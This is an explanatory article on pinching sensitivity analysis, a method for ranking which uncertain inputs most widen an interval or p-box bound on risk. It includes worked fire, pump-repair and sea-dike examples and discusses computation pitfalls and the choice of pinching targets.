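# Pinching Sensitivity Analysis: Finding Which Uncertainties Most Widen a Risk Bound

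## What pinching measures

Pinching sensitivity analysis identifies which uncertain input most widens an estimate of risk. Risk analysts use it when the evidence supports only limits for an input, not a single value. The estimated risk then has limits too. For example, an analyst might be able to show only that the probability of an accident is between 2% and 12%. Research on the inputs would narrow that range, but research costs money, and better knowledge of some inputs would barely move the limits. To decide which input to study, the analyst pretends to know one input exactly, recomputes the range and notes how much it shrinks. The analyst then restores that input's original limits and repeats the process with the next input. Other things being equal, the input that produces the largest shrinkage is the one to study first.

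### Uncertain inputs and how to write them down

Uncertainty about an input can come from lack of knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty, and from real variation in the quantity itself, which is called aleatory uncertainty. Schöbi and Sudret (2016), in *Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, write that further measurements can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty but not natural variability. For example, the highest wave to strike a sea wall differs from year to year, and more data won't change that. But an engineer with only three years of records also has a poor idea of how often very high waves come, which a longer record would improve.

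The line between variation and ignorance is not always sharp. In *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Ferson and Tucker (2006) liken the two to ice and snow, which look quite different until one examines them closely. The report still treats them separately in calculations, using probability theory for variation and interval arithmetic for ignorance.

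The simplest imprecise input is an interval. If an engineer can say only that a valve fails between 10% and 30% of the times it should work, the input is [0.1, 0.3]. The interval doesn't specify which values inside it are more likely. A uniform distribution over the same range is a much stronger claim, because it implies that the true value has an even chance of being below 20%.

A probability box, or p-box, describes a varying quantity whose distribution the analyst does not fully know. It consists of two cumulative curves, and the true cumulative curve must lie between them. A cumulative curve gives, for each value, the probability that the quantity does not exceed it. Suppose the time needed to repair a pump follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one hour and a mean somewhere between eight and nine hours. The probability that a repair takes eight hours or less is 50%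 if the mean is eight and about 16% if the mean is nine, so the p-box spans that range at eight hours. Repeating the calculation for every duration gives both curves. The area between them is the breadth of the p-box, which here is one hour. If the analyst learned the mean exactly, the two curves would merge into one ordinary distribution and the breadth would fall to zero, although repair times would still vary.

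A Dempster-Shafer structure is a list of intervals, each with a share of the probability, called its mass, and the masses add up to one. Schöbi and Sudret build an example from expert opinion. Each expert names an interval, and the analyst weights it by the expert's credibility, assuming that disagreement among the experts reflects real variation in the quantity. If three experts give [1, 3], [2, 5] and [4, 6], with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability that the quantity is 3 or less is at least 0.5, because [1, 3] lies entirely in that range. It is at most 0.8, because [2, 5] overlaps the range and all its mass might lie there. The lower figure is called the belief and the higher the plausibility. Calculating both for every value gives two cumulative curves, which form a p-box.

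### The percentage reduction

To pinch an input, in the usage of Ferson and Tucker, is to reduce its uncertainty hypothetically, as a thought experiment. The value or distribution that takes the input's place is the pinching target. The analyst first computes the result with every input at its full stated uncertainty. This is the baseline bound, T. The result with one input pinched is R, and the score for that input is

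percentage reduction = 100 × (1 − unc(R) / unc(T))

where unc( ) stands for a measure of how uncertain a result is. For the probability of a single event the natural measure is the width of its interval. For a p-box Ferson and Tucker mostly use the breadth, though other measures are possible. A score of 0 means that pinching the input left the result as uncertain as before, and a score of 100 means that no uncertainty of the measured kind remained.

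In a hypothetical plant room, a fire starts during the year with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. If one starts, the fire door fails to contain it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The probability of an uncontained fire is the product of the two. Multiplying the two lower limits, and likewise the two upper limits, gives a baseline bound of [0.02, 0.12], which has a width of 0.10. The analyst then pinches each input in turn to its midpoint.

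| Calculation | Fire starts | Door fails | Uncontained fire | Width | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | [0.1, 0.3] | [0.2, 0.4] | [0.02, 0.12] | 0.10 | – |
| Fire probability pinched | 0.2 | [0.2, 0.4] | [0.04, 0.08] | 0.04 | 60% |
| Door failure pinched | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.3 | [0.03, 0.09] | 0.06 | 40% |

Both inputs have intervals 0.2 wide, so comparing the inputs alone would rank them equally. Recomputing the bound with each input pinched ranks them differently because, in a product, the size of one input scales the uncertainty of the other. The door fails in roughly 0.3 of fires, so removing the uncertainty about the fire narrows the bound by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Fires have a probability of roughly 0.2, so removing the uncertainty about the door narrows it by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the two studies cost the same and could each settle their question, the fire statistics should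 come first.

Pinching the probability of a fire to 0.2 removes the uncertainty about that probability, but whether a fire breaks out in a given year is still a matter of chance. A real study might not arrive at 0.2. If it found a probability of 0.3, the risk would lie in [0.06, 0.12], which is narrower than the baseline range but worse for the building's owner. The percentage reduction therefore estimates how much we would learn from a study, and it doesn't imply that the risk will turn out to be small. Pinching to a different value would also have given a different percentage.

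Pinching scores need not add up to 100%, so the 60% and 40% should not be read as shares of a whole. These two total 100% only because the example multiplies two intervals and pinches each to its midpoint. Ferson and Tucker give a case with three factors, each somewhere in [0, 2]. Fixing any one of them at 1 narrows the product from [0, 8] to [0, 4], so each factor scores 50% and the scores total 150%. With ten such factors, each would still score 50%. The product can reach its upper limit only if all the factors are high together, so fixing any one of them at 1 rules that limit out, and the same narrowing counts in every factor's score. Totals can also fall short of 100%. In another of their examples, a sum of two p-boxes, pinching either one reduced the breadth by about 47%. The scores can be used to rank the inputs, but finding the combined effect of two studies requires pinching both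 inputs at once and recomputing.

### Where the method came from

The idea is older than its application to bounds. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst gives every input a probability distribution, draws values from these distributions, usually thousands of times, and collects the results into an output distribution. A common way to find out which inputs matter is to fix one at its mean, rerun the simulation and compare the output's variance with the original variance.

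In *A Robust Measure of Uncertainty Importance for Use in Fault Tree System Analysis*, Iman and Hora (1990) examined measures of this type for fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures can combine to make a system fail. One measure is the expected reduction in the variance of the system's failure frequency if the uncertainty about a single contributing event were resolved. The others apply the same calculation to the logarithm of the frequency or measure how far the frequency's quantiles shift.

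Analysts also used freezing to check rankings they had obtained by other means. In *Robustness of an uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of early exposure results*, Helton, Johnson and colleagues (1995) used correlation and regression to rank the inputs of MACCS, a computer model of the consequences of nuclear reactor accidents. When they set the inputs ranked as important to their best-estimate values, the uncertainty of the results fell substantially. Doing the same with the less important inputs had little effect.

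The same tests point to a weakness of the Monte Carlo approach, which needs a distribution for every uncertain input. The model had 34 imprecisely known inputs, and Helton and colleagues had assigned them uniform and loguniform distributions. To check whether this choice mattered, they replaced all of these with left-leaning triangular distributions, then with right-leaning ones. The sensitivity results stayed similar. This is reassuring for MACCS but can't be assumed for other models, and an analyst who knows only an input's limits has no evidence for any of these shapes.

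Ferson and Tucker avoided the problem by moving the procedure to probability bounds analysis, which calculates with intervals and p-boxes directly. They describe it in the Sandia report and in a journal article, *Sensitivity analysis using probability bounding* (2006). The move made new comparisons possible, because an analyst can replace a p-box with a precise distribution and so remove the ignorance while keeping the variation. Monte Carlo practice has no equivalent, since its inputs are already precise distributions.

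Monte Carlo analysts who freeze an input usually want to try many values for it and average the results. Pinching doesn't need this step. The counterpart with bounds would be to try every value the input could take and draw limits around all the answers, but that would only reproduce the baseline bound. In the fire example, holding the probability of a fire at 0.1 gives a risk of [0.02, 0.04], and holding it at 0.3 gives [0.06, 0.12]. Together with the results for the values in between, these fill the baseline bound of [0.02, 0.12]. A pinched result therefore always lies inside the baseline bound, as long as the pinching target was among the possibilities the analyst allowed for at the start.

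### Three purposes of sensitivity analysis

The term "sensitivity analysis" covers much more than pinching, and Ferson and Tucker blame some of the confusion in the field on using one name for very different exercises. They distinguish three reasons for doing a sensitivity analysis: to check whether a conclusion is robust, to decide what to control, and to decide what to study.

Checking robustness may not require any pinching, because the baseline bound often shows whether a conclusion holds across all the uncertainty that the analyst has admitted. Suppose a regulator has a tolerance limit, meaning the highest probability of the harm that it will accept. The building passes if the limit for an uncontained fire is 0.15 and fails if it is 0.01, wherever in [0.02, 0.12] the true probability lies, so research would change neither decision. Ferson and Tucker report that such clear verdicts are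 surprisingly common in practice, even when the inputs are very uncertain. If the limit is 0.05, which falls inside the range, better knowledge of the inputs could decide the case.

Control means changing an input. If the owner installs a better door that fails in 0.1 of fires, the risk drops to [0.01, 0.03], which research on the old door could not have achieved. Rankings made for other purposes can mislead when choosing which input to control. Ferson and Tucker work through an invented formula with six inputs, (abc + de)/f. At the central values of the inputs, the output changes at a rate of −35 per unit of f and 10 per unit of a, so a ranking by slope puts f well ahead. But a slope describes very small changes, and a has more room to move than f. When they plotted the output over the whole range of each input, a looked like the better input to control, with little interference from the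 uncertainty of the others, although they add that an analyst would want many more than the five curves they drew for each input before concluding this. For quantities that vary, the useful experiment is to pinch away the aleatory uncertainty, which imitates an engineer holding a dimension or a temperature steady.

The stated aim of *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of early exposure results*, by Helton, Johnson and colleagues, was to identify which inputs of the reactor model deserved further review. The 1995 tests examined the robustness of this analysis. Helton, Johnson and colleagues studied how all 34 inputs affected outcomes such as the number of early deaths and the radiation dose to the population within 10 miles and within 1,000 miles. Across these outcomes, they found six dominant contributors, including the horizontal spread of the plume, the speed at which material settles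 out of it, and the protection from inhaled material for people who do not evacuate. A review could begin with those six and leave the other 28 for later. The online guide *Sensitivity Analysis* uses the term "factor prioritization" for this kind of work and "factor fixing" for the search for inputs with negligible effect.

Pinching serves this third purpose when the analyst removes only epistemic uncertainty. Research could establish that the pump's repairs take 8.5 hours on average, but it could not make every repair take 8.5 hours. Pinching the repair time to the single number 8.5 could therefore credit the study with a narrowing that only a change in the repair process could produce. For planning research, the right replacement is a precise distribution with a mean of 8.5 hours and the original standard deviation of one hour. The choice can change which inputs rank as most important,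 as it did when Ferson and Tucker tried both kinds of pinching on a sea dike.

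## Computing the bound before and after pinching

A pinching score compares two ranges, so a mistake in computing either one can make the wrong input rank first. Most of the work is in computing the baseline bound. Pinching then repeats that calculation with one input replaced.

### The procedure

Suppose the plant room from the earlier example also has sprinklers in the corridor outside. The analysis then takes six steps.

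1. Name the output. Here it is the probability that, in a given year, a fire gets past both the door and the sprinklers.
2. Write the model. The probability is f × d × (1 − s), where f is the probability that a fire starts, d the probability that the door fails to contain it, and s the probability that the sprinklers put out a fire that has passed the door.
3. State the bounds for each input. As before, f lies in [0.1, 0.3] and d in [0.2, 0.4]. The new input, s, lies in [0.5, 0.9].
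4. State what the evidence shows about dependence between the inputs.
5. Compute the baseline bound.
6. Pinch each input in turn and record the percentage reductions.

Step 4 is easy here because each probability is defined for the situation the previous event has created, so multiplying them is correct whether or not the events are linked. Often, however, the records give only separate failure rates. In *Verified computation with probabilities*, Ferson and Siegrist consider two events with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. If the events are independent, the probability that both happen is 0.06. If the analyst knows nothing about how they are linked, it could be anything from 0 (the events never coincide) to 0.2 (the first happens only when the second does). Analysts call these limits Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician who published them in 1935.

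For step 5, the simplest method is the endpoint rule. It applies when the model is monotone, meaning that raising any one input always moves the output in the same direction, whatever the other inputs are. More fires and more door failures raise the risk, and better sprinklers lower it. The highest f, the highest d and the lowest s therefore give the upper limit, 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. The opposite ends give the lower limit, 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002.

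| Calculation | Bound | Width | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | [0.002, 0.060] | 0.058 | – |
| f pinched to 0.2 | [0.004, 0.040] | 0.036 | 38% |
| d pinched to 0.3 | [0.003, 0.045] | 0.042 | 28% |
| s pinched to 0.7 | [0.006, 0.036] | 0.030 | 48% |

The sprinklers rank first. The ranking took four bounds, one for the baseline and one for each input, and each bound took two evaluations of the formula. Trying ten pinching targets for each input would raise the count to 31 bounds. Also pinching the inputs in pairs would add three bounds for each set of targets.

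An analyst who knows that a model is monotone but not in which direction can find out by changing one input at a time. This takes one starting run plus one run per input. If an input raises the output for some values of the other inputs and lowers it for others, the extremes still lie at endpoints of the input ranges, as long as the output never changes direction while one input varies and the rest stay fixed. But the analyst may then have to try every combination of endpoints, which means eight runs for three inputs, 1,024 for ten, and more than a million for twenty.

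Every pinched bound in the table lies inside the baseline bound. This must be so when the original input bounds allow the pinching target and the computed bounds match the true range of the output. Pinching s to 0.3, which its original bounds exclude, would raise the upper limit to 0.084. If a pinched bound extends outside the baseline, the analyst has either chosen a target inconsistent with the original bounds or computed one of the two output bounds inaccurately.

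### Slicing p-boxes

For quantities that vary, the calculation has to handle probabilities and intervals at once. The usual algorithm cuts each p-box into horizontal slices. Each slice is an interval with a share of the probability, called its mass, so slicing turns the p-box into a Dempster-Shafer structure. The algorithm then pairs every slice of one input with every slice of the other, applies the model to each pair of intervals and, if the inputs are independent, multiplies their masses. It adds up the resulting masses to get the two cumulative curves that bound the output.

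For example, how long a broken pump stays out of service depends on the wait for a spare part and the time the repair takes. Half of the parts come from a local depot in one to three hours, and half come from a central store in four to eight. The repair time is normally distributed with a mean between eight and nine hours and a standard deviation of one hour, as before. If we cut off the tails three standard deviations from the mean and use only two slices, the faster half of repairs falls in [5, 9] and the slower half in [8, 12].

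| | Repair in [5, 9], mass 0.5 | Repair in [8, 12], mass 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Part arrives in [1, 3], mass 0.5 | [6, 12], mass 0.25 | [9, 15], mass 0.25 |
| Part arrives in [4, 8], mass 0.5 | [9, 17], mass 0.25 | [12, 20], mass 0.25 |

To bound the probability of an outage longer than 18 hours, the analyst looks for cells that extend past 18. Only [12, 20] does, and part of it lies below 18, so the probability is between 0 and 0.25. The breadth of the result is the mass-weighted average width of the cells, which is 7 hours.

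That figure is much too large. The waiting time has a breadth of 3 hours and the repair time a breadth of 1, so the outage should have a breadth of 4. The extra 3 hours come from the coarse slices, because each interval must cover everything in its slice. Schöbi and Sudret note that such errors always widen the result, so the bound stays safe but becomes less informative. The errors also distort the ranking scores. With exact curves, pinching the waiting time to a precise distribution scores 75% and pinching the repair time scores 25%. With two slices for the repair time, the scores are 43% and 14%. With a hundred slices, they are about 74% and 25%.

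The same effect probably explains why Ferson and Tucker report scores of about 47% for each part of a sum of two p-boxes. Each p-box had a breadth of about 1, so exact curves would give the sum a breadth of 2 and each part a score of 50%. The computed breadth of the sum was 2.12 before pinching and 1.12 after.

Ferson and Tucker's sea dike is a full-scale example of the algorithm. Four of the dike's inputs are intervals, and two, wave height and wave steepness, are p-boxes. Ferson and Tucker cut each p-box into 100 slices, which gave a grid of 10,000 cells, each with a probability mass of 0.0001. For each cell, they used interval arithmetic to compute the margin of strength over stress, which is negative when the dike fails. No cell had a margin that was entirely negative, but the cells whose margins included negative values had a total mass of 0.044, so the probability of failure is between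 0 and 0.044.

This result assumes that the inputs are independent. When Ferson and Tucker dropped that assumption, the upper limit rose to about 0.24. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, shows that dependence changes only the masses, not the slices or the intervals in the cells. If long waits tend to go with long repairs, for example, the cell [12, 20] should have a mass above 0.25. If the analyst knows nothing about dependence, the computer searches all the sets of masses that keep the row and column totals at 0.5. The mass of that cell could then be as high as 0.5, which doubles the upper limit for an outage of more than 18 hours. The search is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation that computers solve reliably. The analyst can also pinch the dependence itself, by replacing "unknown" with a specific assumption.

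Computing time depends mainly on the number of cells. Schöbi and Sudret count two optimisations per cell, one for the lowest output and one for the highest, and each new input multiplies the number of cells. Six p-boxes with 20 slices each make 64 million cells. Iskandar's worked example, about how many imported animals to test for disease, has four inputs with 20 slices each. That makes 160,000 cells with 16 corners each, or up to 2.56 million evaluations for one bound. At one second per evaluation, this would take about a month, and the analyst would have to repeat it for each pinched input.

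Analysts can save time by coarsening a p-box, for instance by replacing it with the plain interval that covers it. The bound remains safe, but the coarsened input's sensitivity score is too high, because pinching it also removes the width that the coarsening added. In a 2011 discussion printed with his and Siegrist's paper, Ferson said that practical applications had used many dozens of inputs but not yet many hundreds.

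### Inputs that appear more than once

A rigorous bound is certain to contain the true answer, but it may be wider than the stated information requires. A best-possible bound is rigorous and also as narrow as that information allows. A rigorous bound may be enough to check a tolerance limit, because if an overly wide range stays below the limit, the true range does too. It may not be enough to rank inputs, because pinching can remove some of the excess width as well as width caused by real uncertainty.

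The usual cause is an input that appears more than once in the formula. Suppose the output is x(1 − x) + y, with x in [0.2, 0.6] and y in [0, 0.2]. Ordinary interval arithmetic evaluates the formula one operation at a time. The term 1 − x lies in [0.4, 0.8], multiplying it by [0.2, 0.6] gives [0.08, 0.48], and adding y gives [0.08, 0.68]. But the product reaches 0.48 only if x is 0.6 in one place and 0.2 in the other. When x has the same value in both places, x(1 − x) ranges from 0.16, at x = 0.2, to 0.25, at x = 0.5, so the correct bound for the output is [0.16, 0.45].

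| Method | Baseline | Width | x pinched to 0.4 | y pinched to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two x's treated as unrelated | [0.08, 0.68] | 0.60 | 67% | 33% |
| Same, with x split into two pieces | [0.12, 0.56] | 0.44 | 55% | 45% |
| Same, with x split into four pieces | [0.14, 0.50] | 0.36 | 44% | 56% |
| Correct range | [0.16, 0.45] | 0.29 | 31% | 69% |
| Endpoints only | [0.16, 0.44] | 0.28 | 29% | 71% |

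The careless calculation reverses the ranking. Uncertainty about x actually contributes a width of 0.09, and the arithmetic adds a spurious 0.31. Pinching x to a single number removes both, so the reduction attributed to x includes the analyst's error. A research budget based on the first row would go to the wrong study.

The best remedy is to rewrite the formula so that each input appears once. Here x(1 − x) equals 0.25 − (x − 0.5)², and interval arithmetic on the second form gives the correct range. If no such form exists, the analyst can split the input's interval into pieces, compute a range for each and join the results. Four pieces are enough to rank y first, although the scores are still noticeably inaccurate. *Imprecise uncertainty management with uncertain numbers to facilitate trustworthy computations* (Chen and Ferson, 2025) lists this method among the computationally demanding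 ones, because the work grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The last row of the table shows the opposite error, a baseline that is slightly too narrow. The formula is not monotone in x, so the endpoint rule misses the peak at 0.5. The ranking does not change, but pinching x to 0.5 would give [0.25, 0.45], which extends outside the computed baseline.

Repeating an input in a formula isn't always harmful. The slope of the dike's face appears twice in Ferson and Tucker's formula, but both appearances change the result in the same direction, so the worst case uses the same value in both places. Ferson and Tucker point out that Monte Carlo programs can also mistakenly treat two appearances of one input as separate quantities. In those programs, the mistake usually makes the output look less uncertain than it is.

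### Models that can only be run

Everything so far assumes that the analyst can see the formula, but many engineering models are black boxes, where the analyst can only supply inputs and read off an output. Some are confidential or too complicated to take apart, and Ferson and Tucker mention organisations that still use programs whose source code has been lost. NASA's uncertainty challenge problems, covered in a later section, also involve black-box models.

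One approach is nested sampling. An outer loop draws a value for everything that is fixed but unknown, such as the average steepness of the waves. An inner loop then simulates the natural variation for those values, which gives one probability of failure. After many rounds the analyst has a range of probabilities. Unlike the bound, this range isn't guaranteed to contain the true probability, and it can be much too narrow. Ferson and Tucker ran 10,000 rounds on the dike, and the highest probability of failure they found was 0.008, less than a fifth of the true upper limit of 0.044. The probability gets close to that limit only when eight unknown quantities are all near particular ends of their ranges. If each is drawn evenly and independently, all eight will fall in the worst tenth of their ranges about once in 100 million rounds. The sampling missed this combination even though nothing in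 the evidence made it implausible.

Searching with an optimisation program works better than drawing parameter values at random. The program can vary the unknown parameters within their intervals to find the lowest probability of failure and then the highest. It still needs a simulation at every step, and random noise in those simulations can throw off the search. The search can also stop at a local optimum and give a range that is too narrow. When the inputs are distributions with uncertain parameters, the result covers only distributions of the assumed shape. If wave heights do not follow the assumed family, the true risk could lie outside the range.

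Slicing also works with black boxes, as long as an optimiser can find the lowest and highest output in each cell. Schöbi and Sudret describe a version that picks combinations of slices at random instead of working through every cell. The amount of computation then no longer multiplies with each new input, but the output curves become estimates with sampling error. A pinching score depends on the difference between two such estimates, and noise can hide a small difference. Using the same random draws for the baseline and the pinched run reduces the noise in that difference.

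If each run takes hours, even these methods take too long. The analyst can then fit a surrogate, a simple formula that imitates the model, to a limited number of runs and use it to compute the bounds. Schöbi and Sudret use polynomials for this and report accurate results from few runs of the original model. The guarantee now depends on how well the surrogate fits, and a poor fit near the corners of the input ranges is especially harmful because the extremes often lie there. Ferson and Tucker recommend carrying the surrogate's known errors through the calculation as an extra uncertain term. This may not help when there are very few runs. Fitting a flat surface in n inputs requires at least n + 1 runs, and with exactly that many the surface passes through every point, so the errors appear to be zero.

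Before fitting, analysts often drop inputs that look unimportant, because fitting is easier with fewer inputs. Ferson and Tucker object that inputs that each matter little can matter a great deal together. Suppose the output is the sum of one input with an interval 1.0 wide and ten inputs with intervals 0.1 wide. The baseline has a width of 2.0, so the large input scores 50% and each small one 5%. Fixing the ten small inputs at their midpoints cuts the baseline width to 1.0 and raises the large input's score to 100%, although nobody has learned anything about the inputs. Dropping inputs also changes the coefficients of the fitted formula, and sometimes their signs. Widening an input, for instance from a p-box to an interval, is a safer way to simplify it because widening never hides uncertainty.

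### Software

Established uncertainty packages mostly wrap a program in a Monte Carlo loop. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021) lists Dakota, COSSAN, UQLab and UQpy as examples, and criticizes such tools for treating every program as a black box even when the user could read its code. The paper uses the term "crystal box" for code that the user can read but will not edit.

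Other packages calculate with intervals and p-boxes directly. *ProbabilityBoundsAnalysis.jl* does so in Julia and accepts partial information about the inputs and their dependence. For Python, Chen and Ferson released pyuncertainnumber, which they describe as research-grade and open-source. A user can pass intervals and p-boxes to an ordinary Python function in place of numbers, or send a black-box model to a separate routine that offers slicing and several kinds of sampling. By default, the package's p-box arithmetic makes no assumption about dependence. This is cautious, but it can give a much wider baseline than assuming independence would, so the user should decide what dependence to assume before comparing scores.

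Analysts who use the software still need to look at the formula. PyUncertainNumber's documentation illustrates its arithmetic with a − b × a + b², in which both inputs appear twice. If a were the interval [2, 3] and b the interval [10, 14], evaluating the expression term by term would give [60, 179], while the true range is [73, 170].

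## Choosing what to replace an input with

A pinching score depends on what the analyst replaces the input with, even when the baseline bound is accurate. Ferson and Tucker describe four kinds of pinching target. Suppose a courier takes between 4 and 7 hours to deliver a part, with an average between 5 and 6. An analyst who takes these figures from a published article may know nothing else about delivery times. The targets could then look like this.

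| Target | Courier example | What it removes | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point value | Every delivery takes 5.5 hours | Ignorance and variation | What if we held the quantity fixed? |
| Precise distribution | Uniform from 4.5 to 6.5 hours | Ignorance | What if we knew exactly how it varies? |
| Interval with no variability | Every delivery takes the same time, somewhere in [5, 6] | Variation | What if it turned out to be constant? |
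| Narrower imprecise input | As before, but with an average between 5.4 and 5.6 | Some ignorance | What if a study told us part of the answer? |

As with the pump repairs, a point value represents a change in how the work is done. The interval with no variability instead represents discovering that a quantity we thought might vary is constant, although we still don't know its value. For the courier, the constant must lie in [5, 6], because a delivery time that never changes equals its own average. Ferson and Tucker call this set of possible constants the core of the p-box. Some p-boxes have no core. For example, the pump's repair time has a standard deviation of one hour, so it must vary, and no constant is consistent with it.

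Most real studies reduce an input's uncertainty without eliminating it. Narrowing an input in this way is called partial pinching. For a p-box with an uncertain mean and variance, Aughenbaugh and Paredis (2007), in *Probability Bounds Analysis as a general approach to sensitivity analysis*, suggest fixing the mean alone, shrinking the interval for the mean, or fixing both the mean and the variance. The analyst could also choose another set of distributions inside the p-box.

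### Eight studies of a sum

Ferson and Tucker tried different targets on a simple model, the sum of two quantities A and B. In the first seven of their eight studies, A has a uniform distribution with a minimum between 4 and 5 and a maximum between 5 and 6. B has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean between 8 and 9. The eighth study uses different inputs.

| Study | Dependence in the baseline | Baseline breadth | What they pinched | Reduction |
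|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent | 2.12 | A to a precise distribution | 47.1% |
| 2 | Independent | 2.12 | B to a precise distribution | 47.2% |
| 3 | Unknown | 3.05 | A to a precise distribution | 32.8% |
| 4 | Unknown | 3.05 | B to a precise distribution | 32.8% |
| 5 | Unknown | 3.05 | Dependence to independence | 30.5% |
| 6 | Independent | 2.12 | A to a point value | 50.4% |
| 7 | Independent | 2.12 | B to a point value | 52.4% |
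| 8 | Independent | Different inputs | A to an interval with no variability | 32.3% |

If the inputs are independent, replacing either one with a precise distribution removes about 47% of the breadth, although B varies far more than A. B has a variance of 1, while the target for A, a uniform distribution from 4.5 to 5.5, has a variance of 0.083. Even the widest uniform distribution that fits A's bounds has a variance of only 0.33. The scores are nearly equal because the two p-boxes are equally broad. The same inputs would score differently in other models. In *Consistent Sensitivity Indices for p-Boxes*, Hübler (2023) squared the first input before adding the second. Removing the ignorance about the first input then cut the breadth by 91%, and removing it for the second cut the breadth by 9%.

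When the analyst makes no assumption about dependence, the baseline breadth grows to 3.05. Ferson and Tucker removed 30.5% of that breadth by pinching only the dependence, replacing it with independence. This was nearly as much as they removed by pinching A or B to a precise distribution. The research needed would be different, though, because how A and B are linked can't be learned from any number of separate measurements of each. For the pump, someone would have to record both the wait for the part and the repair time for the same breakdowns.

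Point values score slightly higher than precise distributions, at 50.4% for A and 52.4% for B. Breadth measures only ignorance, so removing the variation as well should not raise the score here, and the differences probably come from slicing. If the baseline makes no assumption about dependence, the same point values score 65.5% and 66.9%. These scores are higher because the baseline is wider, while the pinched results are unchanged because dependence makes no difference when one quantity is constant.

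In study 8, A has the same bounds as the courier's delivery time, and B is a triangular distribution with an imprecise minimum, peak and maximum. Treating A as a constant somewhere in the interval [5, 6] cut the breadth of the sum by 32.3%. Removing variation reduced this measure of ignorance because the analyst did not know how A varied, so the original p-box had to cover many patterns of variation. That p-box has a breadth of about 2.6, compared with 1 for the interval. The sum's highest possible variance also fell, from 3.42 to 1.2.

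### How much the target matters

The main weakness of pinching is that the analyst has to guess which value or distribution to replace the input with, since the analysis would be unnecessary if the true one were known. Sometimes a best estimate or the figure from a preliminary assessment is an obvious choice, but often many replacements fit the evidence equally well.

To see how much the choice of target matters, Ferson and Tucker repeated their eight studies with other targets that the original bounds allowed. In five of them, the score did not change. When they pinched A, the score ranged from 46.2% to 50.4% with independence assumed (study 1) and from 0 to 65.6% with the dependence unknown (study 3).

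Three targets for A show why the second range is so much wider. The figures below are for exact curves, without slicing errors.

| Target for A | Breadth if independent | Reduction | Breadth if dependence unknown | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 2 | – | 3 | – |
| Constant at 5 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 67% |
| Uniform from 4.5 to 5.5 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 33% |
| Uniform from 4 to 6 | 1 | 50% | 3 | 0% |

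If A and B are independent, replacing A with any precise target leaves B as the only source of breadth in the result. The small differences between targets that Ferson and Tucker found probably come from dividing the targets into slices for the calculation, since a wider target has wider slices.

With unknown dependence, variation in A also widens the bound. Depending on how A and B are linked, a given percentile of the sum could be lower or higher, and the bound has to cover both cases. In this example, the lowest possible value for any percentile is A's minimum plus B's lowest value for that percentile, and the highest is A's maximum plus B's highest value for it. The gap between them is A's full range plus 1. A uniform distribution from 4 to 6 covers the same range as the original p-box, so replacing the p-box with it doesn't narrow the bound.

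Studying A could still be useful even though its score is 0, but an analyst who pinched only one thing at a time would miss this. Suppose research showed that A is uniform from 4 to 6 and that A and B are independent. The breadth would fall from 3 to 1, a reduction of 67%, whereas learning about the dependence alone would reduce it by 33%.

In a product, an input's score can depend on which point value replaces it. In the first plant-room example, which had no sprinklers, pinching each input to its midpoint gave scores of 60% for the fire probability and 40% for the door. The fire probability's score is 80% if it is pinched to 0.1, the bottom of its range, and 40% if it is pinched to 0.3, the top. The door's score falls from 60% to 20% as the pinched value for its probability of failing in a fire rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

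### Reporting a range of scores

As a remedy, Ferson and Tucker propose considering every target consistent with the original bounds and reporting the lowest and highest scores. Aughenbaugh and Paredis give the example of one input that scores 30–50% and another that scores 10–15%. The first is probably the better one to study, because it scores higher whichever targets the analyst picks. In the sea dike study, the ranges for the three highest-scoring inputs did not overlap either. Hall's *Sensitivity indices for imprecise probability distributions* also replaces single scores with lower and upper ones, but for variance-based indices.

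In the fire example, the ranges are 40–80% for the fire probability and 20–60% for the door. They overlap, so the midpoint ranking that put the fire statistics first could be wrong. The ranking holds whenever the target for the fire probability is below the target for the door, which is the case in seven-eighths of the area if we plot all the possible pairs of targets. This doesn't mean the ranking has a seven-in-eight chance of being right, because the intervals don't specify which values are more likely.

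Analysts can instead average over many targets. Bi, Broggi and colleagues, in *The Bhattacharyya distance*, call reliance on a single target an "obvious defect". They place an evenly spaced grid over an input's possible parameters, pinch the input to each point in turn and average the uncertainty that remains. For the first of three inputs in a test function, ten values for each of two parameters gave 100 targets, which took about 12 minutes to run on a desktop computer.

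However, the average depends on the grid. An evenly spaced grid gives every target the same weight, but the analyst used intervals because the evidence didn't support such weights. Bi and colleagues also report how much the remaining uncertainty varies from target to target, which is useful. One of their indices multiplies the average reduction by this variation, which is less useful. It would give B in the A+B example a score of zero because every allowed target for B leaves the same uncertainty, even though pinching B removes about half of the breadth.

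### When sampling can't cover every target

The full range of scores is easy to find for some inputs and very hard to find for others. *Global sensitivity analysis in the context of imprecise probabilities (p-boxes)* (Schöbi and Sudret, 2017) distinguishes parametric p-boxes from free ones. In a parametric p-box, such as A in the first seven studies, the analyst knows the distribution's family and has intervals for its parameters. Two numbers, its minimum and maximum, specify each possible target for A, so a computer can search the targets thoroughly. For B, one number is enough.

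A free p-box allows any cumulative curve between its bounds, including step-shaped curves for quantities that take only a few separate values. The courier's delivery time is almost as unrestricted, since it can have any distribution between 4 and 7 hours with an average between 5 and 6. No finite list of parameters describes all such distributions, so a program could try thousands of uniform, triangular and other familiar shapes and still miss the one that gives the lowest or highest score.

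Dependence raises the same difficulty, because two quantities can be linked in infinitely many ways. Ferson and Tucker varied the correlation from −1 to 1 within a few standard families and found reductions between 30.4% and 32.5%. They warn that this range may be incomplete. Leaving out other kinds of dependence matters little for a sum, because with exact curves any fully specified dependence would leave a breadth of 2 and give a score of 33%. In other models, the score could depend heavily on the type of dependence.

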